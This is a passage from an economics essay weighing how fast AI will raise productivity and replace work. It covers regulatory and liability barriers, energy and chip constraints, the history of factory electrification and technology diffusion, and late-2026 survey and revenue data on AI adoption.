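Competition is weak in hospitals, schools and government offices, and laws restrict who may do the work. A hospital whose staff and software are ready for AI may still need a regulator's permission, a doctor's signature and an insurer willing to pay. Voters can demand stricter rules or block a data centre in their area. Even without opposition, AI companies need electricity, chips and buildings, which take time to supply.

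### Licences, liability and human sign-off

Licensing laws reserve some work for qualified people, so in most places a machine may not prescribe a drug on its own, even if it would choose the right one. Liability law decides who pays when a patient is harmed, which gives a hospital a reason to keep a doctor in charge. Some rules require a person to approve every decision. An insurance company can stop checking its AI system's work once it trusts the system, but a hospital under such a rule cannot. Better AI therefore saves the hospital's doctors no more time unless it also makes the checking faster.

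Imas told Patel that the same is true of lawyers. Clients need someone who will stand behind the work and whom they can fire, regardless of whether a person or a machine does it better.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness, shows how long a capable system can take to come into wide use. In 2017 the company IDx tried its AI system on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. It detected 87 percent of the patients who needed a specialist and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*).

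| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | IDx tests the system in clinics |
| April 2018 | The US Food and Drug Administration lets clinics use it without a specialist to interpret the images |
| 2021 | American doctors get a standard code for billing insurers |
| 2022 | Medicare, the public insurer for older people, sets a national payment rate |
| Mid-2023 | A large database of insurance claims contains about 15,000 for this kind of screening |

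The last figure comes from *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two. So six years after the trial, AI did only a tiny share of this screening, even if the database missed most of the AI screenings. Use has probably grown since.

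Most of the delay came after the safety regulator approved IDx's system, about a year after the trial. Clinics then waited almost four years for a national payment rate. IDx had dealt with liability by accepting responsibility for its system's mistakes, but clinics still had to buy cameras, train staff to use them and find specialists for patients who needed treatment.

### Does competition wear the rules down?

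People who expect rapid change reply that places with strict rules will lose business to places with looser ones. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona the next day. Competition between states had made permission easier to get, but Arizona suspended Uber's tests fifteen months later, after one of the cars killed a pedestrian there.

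Phil Trammell, the Epoch AI economist, makes a broader version of the argument. He told Patel that licensing rules and the custom of trusting only people to be judges, jurors and legislators seem "transitional" to him. People have changed how they organise politics many times, and once political systems run by AI are much more efficient, he expects them to out-compete the others.

Trammell may be right about the long run, but his argument doesn't show whether the transition will take five years or fifty. Competition is also weaker for services people use locally. A country that insisted on human judges would lose little trade, and its citizens might prefer human judges. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* describes "moral limits", tasks that may need a person because they call for moral judgment. Rules based on the belief that a task needs a person for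 moral reasons will probably last longer than rules that mainly protect a profession's income.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. It describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases. The 69-year gap is therefore weak evidence about how long law or adoption might delay the change. It mostly shows that people give very different answers when researchers ask about occupations instead of tasks.

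### Voters and data centres

Public opposition can slow AI even where no law yet restricts it. Residents who expect a data centre to raise their electricity bills, for example, can press local officials to refuse it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that communities are increasingly resisting such projects. It adds that data centres do not have to raise prices. Where there is spare power, a large and steady customer can lower them by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Opposition may therefore depend on whether technology companies or households pay for new power lines.

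AI became a prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well. It considers strong legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

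The election shows that politicians think voters care about AI, but it is weaker evidence that voters want less of it at work. A rise in unemployment could make them want less. Imas told Patel that an increase of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency if it happened fast. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, which would be a much larger shock. Very rapid automation could therefore provoke a reaction that slows it down, while gradual job losses might attract little attention. Governments could instead leave AI alone and give money to people who lost their jobs, as many did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

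### Slower development and slower use

Some leaders of AI companies want to slow development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes letting the government block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

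These proposals would slow the development of new AI, but an insurer could keep installing models already on sale. A rule that requires a doctor's signature slows the use of existing AI while researchers continue to improve it. Opposition to data centres can slow both development and use, since companies need data centres to train new models and to run old ones.

Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and companies then wait 90 days before using it to build the next. Each generation would take nine months in total, so a capability threshold four generations away would arrive after three years instead of two. If automated research cut the building time to two months, the same wait would more than double the time between generations, from two months to five. The proposed wait would therefore do most to slow the explosive progress that some people on the West Coast expect,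 and would matter much less if firms need decades to make good use of AI.

A company or country that waits may also lose its lead to a competitor that does not. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort.

### Electricity and chips

In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projection implies growth of about 16 percent a year, close to the 17 percent growth in 2025. The IEA therefore expects rapid growth to continue but not to speed up, even though the largest technology companies planned to raise their investment by about 75 percent in 2026.

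One reason physical supply could slow the change is that power lines take longer to build than data centres. New transmission lines take four to eight years in rich countries, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can now supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

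A few very large projects make up much of the expected demand. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the planned capacity of 93 large AI sites at around 50 gigawatts. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, or about 85 percent of the increase the IEA projects. Data centres use less than their full capacity, but delays at a few dozen sites could still noticeably change the world total.

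Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by building their own gas power stations. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply from these stations requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Developers also have to wait for turbines, because orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. Chips are also scarce, and the IEA expects a shortage of fast memory for AI chips to continue until at least the end of 2027. Patel points out that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although much better chips are now on sale.

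People who expect rapid change can point to the same price as a reason for optimism, because high rents reward anyone who supplies more computing power. Companies have responded quickly. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Better rules could also speed up grid connections. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to grids around the world. Grid operators could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these fairly soon with better technology and more flexible terms, such as faster connections for data centres that agree to use less power when demand is high.

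Efficiency may matter even more. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, they could handle 300,000 times as many simple queries in 2030 as in 2025. If they instead ran only agent tasks that each needed 1,000 times the energy of a simple query, they could still do 300 tasks for every query they handled in 2025. But if energy per task fell only threefold a year, they could do fewer of these agent tasks in 2030 than they did simple queries in 2025.

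Shortages of power and chips seem more likely to delay AI by years than by decades. The IEA expects data centres to use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and thinks demand could grow faster after that as suppliers catch up. But it warns that technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction needed themselves. If investors lost confidence in AI, the money could run out before the power lines were finished.

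### Building the robots

Robots could take longer to supply. Even if they could do most physical work, factories would have to build them in huge numbers. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* counts about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. If production doubled every year from that level, factories would need a little over eight years to build 160 million, roughly one for every American worker. If each robot worked day and night and could replace three people, they would need about six and a half years. Production might grow even faster if robots helped build other robots, but in the first few years factories would still make too few to replace many workers.

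### Work that people want other people to do

Even if the law allows AI to do any job, the public accepts this, and there are enough chips and robots, people may still want other people to do some of the work. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes more than art and live performance. For example, AI could take over a doctor's paperwork and choose the treatment, but patients might pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

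Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which could easily automate coffee-making. The company tried using more machines and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. In an experiment with art prints, Imas and a colleague also found that people bid 44 percent more for a human-made print if it was the only copy than if there were many. For prints made by AI, the difference was 21 percent. People seem to think anyone could reproduce AI's work. But art is an unusual product, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how much people would pay for a human nurse or accountant.

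Imas expects the relational sector to grow as people get richer. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Teaching, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. If AI made other things cheap, people could spend more on these services, and workers who had lost their jobs could move into them.

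The same shift would slow growth, because a nurse can't care for many more patients in an hour without giving each less attention. Suppose people spend 70 percent of their money on machine-made goods and 30 percent on human services. Output of machine-made goods grows by 40 percent a year, while the amount of human services stays the same. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between machine-made goods and human services.

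| Years from the start | Share spent on machine-made goods (σ = 0.5) | Economic growth (σ = 0.5) | Share spent on machine-made goods (σ = 2) | Economic growth (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | 70% | 28% |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 84% | 34% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% | 93% | 37% |

In both cases, machines produce 29 times as much after ten years. With the lower value of σ, machine-made goods become so cheap that they make up very little of total spending, and growth falls to 3 percent. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, expects AI to follow this path. Writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, she notes that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of Britain's GDP, although the rest of the economy could not work without it.

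Trammell doubts that the relational sector will become so important, because inventors keep creating new machine-made products. In the example, these new products would have much the same effect as a higher σ. In a comment on Imas's essay, he argues that comparing rich and poor households today is misleading, because both choose from the same products, whereas a growing economy adds new ones.

Nobody has the data to settle this. Imas told Patel that researchers would have to ask customers how much they would pay for a service that machines provided entirely, and how much more they would pay if a person did one specific task. The answers would show only what people want now. People might get used to AI therapists and stop caring whether a person is involved, or they might care more as human attention became rarer. Surveys also can't measure demand for products that don't exist yet.

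The size of the effect also depends on how much people invest, because GDP includes new machines and factories as well as what households consume. If people invested half of what they produced, a preference for human services would affect only the other half. Patel observes that the richest people keep most of their wealth in companies that build more data centres. Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and may end up owning nearly everything, so very little of the world's spending would go to human workers. Imas replies that if people ran out of things they wanted from machines, investment would earn less and the rich would have more reason to spend on services from other people.

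## What do earlier technologies show about the speed of change?

People on both coasts use history to support their forecasts. Those who expect gradual change often point to electricity, which took about 40 years to transform American factories. Those who expect fast change point out that growth rose after people began farming and again after they industrialised, and that some East Asian economies grew by around 10 percent a year for long periods.

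### How factories switched to electricity

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in 1882, was the first plant to produce and distribute electricity commercially, according to *Electric Light and Power*, a study of the industry. Factories probably began using electric motors to drive machines the following year. But by 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machines. The shares below come from horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

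| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Share of motor power that ran on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what changed inside the factories. Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if workers needed only a few machines. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

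At first, owners replaced only the steam engine with electric motors. At one Connecticut textile mill, two large motors turned the old shafts, which drove 1,700 looms. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Engineers then began to put a separate motor on every machine, but this method, called unit drive, became the most common only after the First World War.

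The early changes saved little money. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of total costs. Unit drive brought much larger gains because owners could place machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and stop one machine without stopping the others. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same space, machines and workers.

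### Why it took so long

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". In the passages quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), David attributes the delay largely to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Owners had little reason to scrap steam engines and buildings that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories for many different industries.

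Devine adds two other causes. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive. Electricity was also hard to buy. Many factories generated their own until around the First World War, when large power stations made purchased electricity cheaper.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tests these explanations with records of individual factories in North Carolina. Only 5 percent of the state's cotton mills used electricity in 1905, but 83 percent did by 1926. Factories that switched became more productive than those that did not. Factories with water power, which had more invested in their old equipment, were slower to switch than those with steam. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily.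 A hydroelectric plant also made factories more likely to switch, but only those within about 30 kilometres.

The gains eventually became very large. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

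### How much of the 1920s boom came from electricity?

David and Wright also emphasise another common cause besides electricity, the end of mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use less labour just as electric factories made that easier.

The boom may also have started earlier than David thought. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) separates the long-run trend in output per worker from the business cycle and finds that the American trend accelerated mostly between 1906 and 1924. If so, the gains began about 24 years after Pearl Street, when motors supplied less than a quarter of factory power. Britain's and Japan's trends also accelerated, but later. Germany's did not, perhaps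 because the First World War damaged its economy so badly.

The most important challenge is that electricity's effect on the whole economy may have been small. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) estimates that electricity added about 0.23 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the American private economy during the 1920s, only 14 percent of the total. Electricity mattered much more in manufacturing. Damron reports that economic historians credit it with between a quarter and half of that sector's productivity growth in the decade. But most of the economy was outside manufacturing. In the older figures that David and Wright use, productivity rose over the decade by 76 percent in manufacturing but by only 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

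Electricity's effect in its best decade, 0.23 points a year, is close to the OECD's lower forecast for AI, 0.25. A forecast that seems low may therefore imply that AI will matter about as much as electricity did in that decade. However, the estimate for electricity leaves out many benefits, such as better light at home, and counts indirect gains only in manufacturing.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

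In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied in his 1990 article that it was too early to expect large gains. The first microprocessors were then about 20 years old, the same age as Edison's electric lamp in 1900.

Businesses also had fewer computers than Solow's remark suggests. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979. By 1990 the share was about 14 percent, roughly the share that electric motors had reached in factories in the early 1900s. The J-curve may also explain some of the delay.

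From the mid-1990s until the boom ended in the mid-2000s, American output per hour grew about one percentage point a year faster than it had over the previous two decades. After ten years, output per hour was about 10 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate, a large gain but far from explosive growth.

David's comparison with electricity was therefore a good reason to expect a boom but a poor guide to its length. According to David and Wright, the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that continued into the 1970s. The computer boom lasted about a decade. The two technologies also differed before their booms. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) finds that firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that productivity slowed more when information technology arrived than when electricity did.

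### How long countries take to adopt a technology

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. It inferred the adoption dates from how use grew. Use normally rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where use is still rising steeply probably adopted the technology recently.

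The lag varies widely between technologies. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, it averages 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so lags of 10 and 80 years are both within one standard deviation of the average. Newer technologies also spread faster. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, quotes Comin and Hobijn's finding that the lag falls by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

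Later studies support both findings. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies and finds an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. It finds that the lag has fallen from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years since 2000.

Adoption lags have probably fallen, but the latest average may be too low. No technology invented since 2000 can yet have a lag of 30 years, so the slowest adopters may be missing from the average. Countries can also adopt a technology without using it much. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as rich ones.

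The main problem with applying these studies to AI is that they measure when a technology arrives in a country, not how long firms take to benefit from it. The United States had commercial electricity as soon as Pearl Street opened, so its measured lag was close to zero, but its factories still took decades to reorganise. A short adoption lag for AI would therefore be weak evidence that productivity gains will arrive soon.

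### Has growth sped up before?

World income per person has risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution began over 200 years ago. Growth must have been far slower before then, because a tenfold rise every 200 years would have multiplied income per person by ten billion over the previous 2,000 years.

In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu argued that growth had also risen when people moved from hunting and gathering to farming, so another acceleration would not be unusual. He attributed the pattern to a loop in which a larger population has more inventors, whose ideas raise output and allow the population to grow further. The loop weakened because human populations can grow by only a few percent a year. Companies could build AI workers much faster, so AI might restart the loop.

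Clancy replied that electricity, modern chemistry and computers changed how people lived, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. A decade of growth at 20 percent a year would equal about 90 years at the usual rate. He accepted that past accelerations in growth make this more plausible, but pointed out that a sudden increase in intelligence had not caused any of them.

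The earlier accelerations are good evidence that growth is not permanently limited to 2 percent, but much weaker evidence that it could become explosive within ten years, because the transitions were slow. Farming took thousands of years to spread. Even during and after the Industrial Revolution, British total factor productivity never grew by more than 0.8 percent a year, according to Bakker and colleagues. The second transition was faster than the first, so the next could be faster still, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

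### Why copying is faster than inventing

East Asia offers examples of very fast growth within a single lifetime, but this was catch-up growth, based on methods that richer countries already used. Comin and Hobijn find that the rapid rise of Japan before the Second World War, and of economies such as South Korea and Singapore after it, coincided with large falls in their adoption lags. In a simple version of their model, a country's productivity is

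A = A₀ × e^(g × (t − D))

Here A₀ is a constant, t is the year, D is the adoption lag in years and g is how fast the best available technology improves. The growth rate is then

growth of A = g × (1 − yearly change in D)

Suppose the best technology improves by 2 percent a year and a country cuts its lag by two years every year. The country then gains three years of improvements each year, so its productivity grows by 6 percent a year. A lag that starts at 40 years takes 15 years to fall to 10. Once the lag stops falling, growth returns to 2 percent.

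The United States already uses most of the best technology, so it has little to gain from copying other countries. To sustain growth of 10 percent a year, it would need inventions that do not yet exist. But East Asia's experience counts against one argument for slow change, that societies cannot reorganise quickly. Within a generation, millions of people there moved from farms to factories and offices, and builders put up whole cities.

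Britain's electrification also shows how much copying helps. David and Wright report that Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, although Britain had been slower to build large regional networks. British firms could avoid many mistakes American firms had already made.

People who expect fast growth could reply that AI might invent things faster than firms can use them. If AI produced 30 years' worth of inventions in five years, even the richest countries would have a lot of catching up to do. But they would have no working example to copy. The first hospital to run mostly on AI would have to learn by trial and error, as the first electric factories did. Later hospitals could change much faster.

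### Why the COVID-19 vaccines spread so quickly

Scientists at Moderna designed a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days after the virus's genome was published. Regulators in several countries authorised the first vaccines that December. A year later, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose.

Covid-19 vaccines could be developed and delivered quickly for several reasons. Researchers had worked on the underlying methods for decades. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined results as they came in. The virus was so common that trials produced answers quickly. Countries already had clinics and staff who could give injections, and most patients had a strong reason to want one.

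Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of delay. He told the podcast Justified Posteriors in 2026 that the vaccine existed in January 2020 and that "everything from then until it diffused was government". This overstates the government's role, because scientists needed trials to find out whether the vaccine was safe and effective, and companies needed time to make billions of doses. Still, governments could have delayed the vaccines for years by following their usual procedures.

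A vaccine also asks very little of the person who receives it, and so does a smartphone. Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, mentioned smartphones as evidence that technologies now spread faster. Bryan replied that adoption has four stages:

1. Individuals use it to do their existing tasks better.
2. Organisations use it for existing tasks.
3. Organisations take on new tasks that it makes worthwhile.
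4. Organisations take on new tasks that also require suppliers, regulators or other outsiders to change.

Students who use AI for homework are at the first stage, while driverless taxis require the fourth. Bryan said he had not found any large, established organisation that had reached the third stage with AI for anything important. People could use a smartphone without reorganising a company, so smartphones are better evidence about the first stage than about the later ones.

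The vaccines show that governments can remove barriers quickly in an emergency. Firms may also change faster when their survival is at stake. A hospital that is coping reasonably well without AI is under no such pressure, even if AI would save it a lot of money.

### How similar is AI to electricity?

AI avoids some of the causes of delay that held back electric factories, but not all of them.

| Cause of delay | Electric factories | AI |
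|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Utilities had to build power stations and lines | Users already have the internet, although companies still need to build data centres |
| Old equipment | Owners waited until buildings and engines wore out | Offices can change software quickly, but factories and hospitals have expensive equipment |
| Cost of starting | Owners had to buy motors and wiring | Firms can pay for many AI services by the month |
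| Expert help | Few engineers knew how to design an electric factory | People can give AI instructions in ordinary language, and it can write much of the code to install itself |
| Retraining | Workers and managers had to learn new routines | They still do |
| Trust | People could see when a motor stopped | People may not notice when AI makes a mistake |

Old equipment could slow change much more in some industries than in others. Suppose firms replace a quarter of their software every year but only 5 percent of their buildings and heavy machinery. Replacing half of the old software would take about two and a half years, compared with about 13 years for the buildings and machinery. An accounting firm could therefore change much faster than a steelworks. Besiroglu argues that AI will need fewer changes in any case, because one system could take over many tasks at once.

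The first electric factories are a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Owners could easily replace a steam engine with an electric motor, but they gained little until they rearranged the factory. Similarly, a firm that used drop-in remote workers without reorganizing might do existing jobs more cheaply but miss most of the possible gain.

However, AI that can replace workers could have large effects sooner than electricity did, which favours the West Coast view. Energy was at most about 3 percent of a factory's costs, so replacing the steam engine could not save much. Labour, by contrast, receives about two thirds of American GDP. If AI did a tenth of that work at half the cost, it would save about 3 percent of GDP even if businesses did not reorganise.

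How far along AI is on electricity's timeline also depends on why factories were slow to electrify. If they were mainly waiting for cheap power from utilities, AI already has most of its network and may be close to where electricity was in 1914. If they were mainly waiting for old buildings to wear out and for managers to learn, AI may be closer to 1900. Damron finds evidence for both explanations, so it is unclear which date is the better comparison.

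### Why history cannot fix a date

Even the start and end dates for these comparisons are open to choice. American manufacturing productivity surged in 1919, 37 years after Pearl Street. If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its surge would begin in 2059. The computer boom began about 24 years after Intel's first commercial microprocessor of 1971, which would put AI's surge in 2046. Ristuccia and Solomou's earlier date for electricity also gives 2046. If the AI era instead began in 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, each projected date would be ten years earlier.

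Economists also have very few technologies to compare. Almost every list of general purpose technologies includes steam, electricity and computing, according to Damron, but there is less agreement about the rest. These three spread under different laws, wages and levels of education, and none of them could help install itself. People also remember them because they succeeded, so such lists leave out technologies that once looked equally promising but never raised productivity much.

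David and Wright gave a similar warning about computers in 1999. They thought the history of electricity could explain why computers had not yet produced large gains, but could not guarantee those gains or predict how fast computers would spread. That depended on decisions businesses and governments had yet to make.

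## What do the data on AI's use, productivity and jobs show so far?

By late 2026 many firms used AI for something, but few people used it for much of their work. AI had little visible effect on productivity or total employment, although employment of young workers was weakening in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Building data centres was adding noticeably to economic growth. Most of these findings fit both views, but a few favour one over the other.

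### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work?

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI run from 18 to 69 percent. The low figure comes from a US Census Bureau study, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, got the high figure by surveying nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Earlier surveys of American workers suggest that almost half use AI, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

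| Measure | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in a business function | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 32% |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | Published in early 2026 | 69% |
| Time executives spend using AI | Published in early 2026 | 1.5 hours a week |

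The first two figures differ because large firms are more likely to use AI. If a town has nine shops with two employees each and one factory with 82, and only the factory uses AI, 10 percent of firms use it but 82 percent of employees work for a firm that does. Executives may also count their firm as a user because a few employees have a chatbot, while the Census Bureau asks about use in a business function.

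None of the three percentages measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether each employee asks a chatbot one question a month or AI answers most of its customers' questions. The time executives spend using AI is a better measure, and 1.5 hours is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if every hour with AI saved another hour, executives would save less than 4 percent of their time. So it is unsurprising that nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

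Records from AI companies give a different picture. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says that in about half of American jobs, at least some people use the company's Claude for a quarter or more of the tasks. This shows that Claude has many uses, but a task can count even if only a few of the people who do it use AI.

### What economists and executives told the Federal Reserve

On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh held a conference in San Francisco on AI, productivity and jobs. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists there described AI use as "wide but shallow" and said that firms, not the technology, set the pace of adoption. They also warned that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", like the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. The agenda in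 the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists Nick Bloom of Stanford, who worked on the survey of executives, and Cecilia Rouse, head of the Brookings Institution.

Executives at the conference described much deeper use. According to Brown, Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. At Providence, a large hospital group, AI that writes up appointments saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

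These examples come from enthusiastic users, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. They also measure different things. When a doctor saves two hours, the hospital's output rises if the doctor sees more patients but not if the doctor goes home earlier, although that may make the doctor much happier.

People with either view expect wide but shallow use, those on the East Coast side because firms can buy AI long before they reorganise around it, and those on the West Coast side because they think AI has not been able to do whole jobs. Start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own. This detail from the conference favours the East Coast explanation, as the uptake of Claude Code did.

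### What revenue adds

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than "shallow" use might suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, reaching almost $10 billion by 2025. But that is only about 0.03 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Revenue can therefore grow very quickly while AI does little of the economy's work.

Individual firms also spend little on AI. In a study of American companies, the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs counted firms as heavy users if they spent about $30 or more per employee a month on AI, according to Ellison (2026). That is about $360 a year, or less than half of 1 percent of the $80,000 a firm might spend on an employee.

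Revenue has grown rapidly, as proponents of the West Coast view predicted, so it is hard to argue that customers find AI useless. This growth is weaker evidence against the East Coast view, which is compatible with firms buying AI quickly. But if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2027, about 3 percent of American GDP. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for a tool they used for an hour or two a week.

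### Why AI barely appears in productivity figures

McCrory discussed this with the economist Jason Furman at Harvard on 23 September 2026. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said the biggest puzzle about AI is its small effect on economic data. An article by 赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, includes a partial transcript in Chinese.

Furman said in September that American labour productivity had risen by 13 percent since 2019, or a little under 2 percent a year. He was unsure whether AI had contributed half a percentage point of that total or nothing at all. Total factor productivity had not really risen. In April, Tawil had named Furman among the economists who saw early signs of AI in productivity statistics, so he was not a long-standing sceptic of AI's effect.

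McCrory replied that new technologies can take decades to spread, and that firms first have to organise their data so AI can use it. He also said productivity was growing faster in the parts of the economy that use AI heavily. This is consistent with AI helping, but industries such as software also had fast productivity growth before ChatGPT.

Furman suggested the J-curve as another explanation. He said he had written 900,000 lines of code with AI in six months, which should make him more productive for the rest of his life, but that he had not otherwise been very productive during that time.

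### How time saved becomes 1.8 percentage points

McCrory estimates that current models and patterns of use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if the savings Anthropic sees among its users spread through the economy over the next ten years. The estimate does not show that AI is already adding that much.

The calculation starts with the tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic estimates how much time AI saves on each one, then weights the saving by how much the economy spends on that kind of work. A simplified version is

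total gain in labour productivity = 1/(1 − Σ wᵢsᵢ) − 1

Here wᵢ is task i's share of all paid work and sᵢ is the share of time that AI saves on it. If AI saves 80 percent of the time on tasks that make up a fifth of paid work, it saves 16 percent of all working time. People can then produce 19 percent more in the same hours. Spread over ten years, that gain is about 1.8 percent a year.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

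- **Adoption:** everyone who does these tasks eventually uses AI as well as today's users do. If only half of them did, the gain in the example would be about 0.8 points a year.
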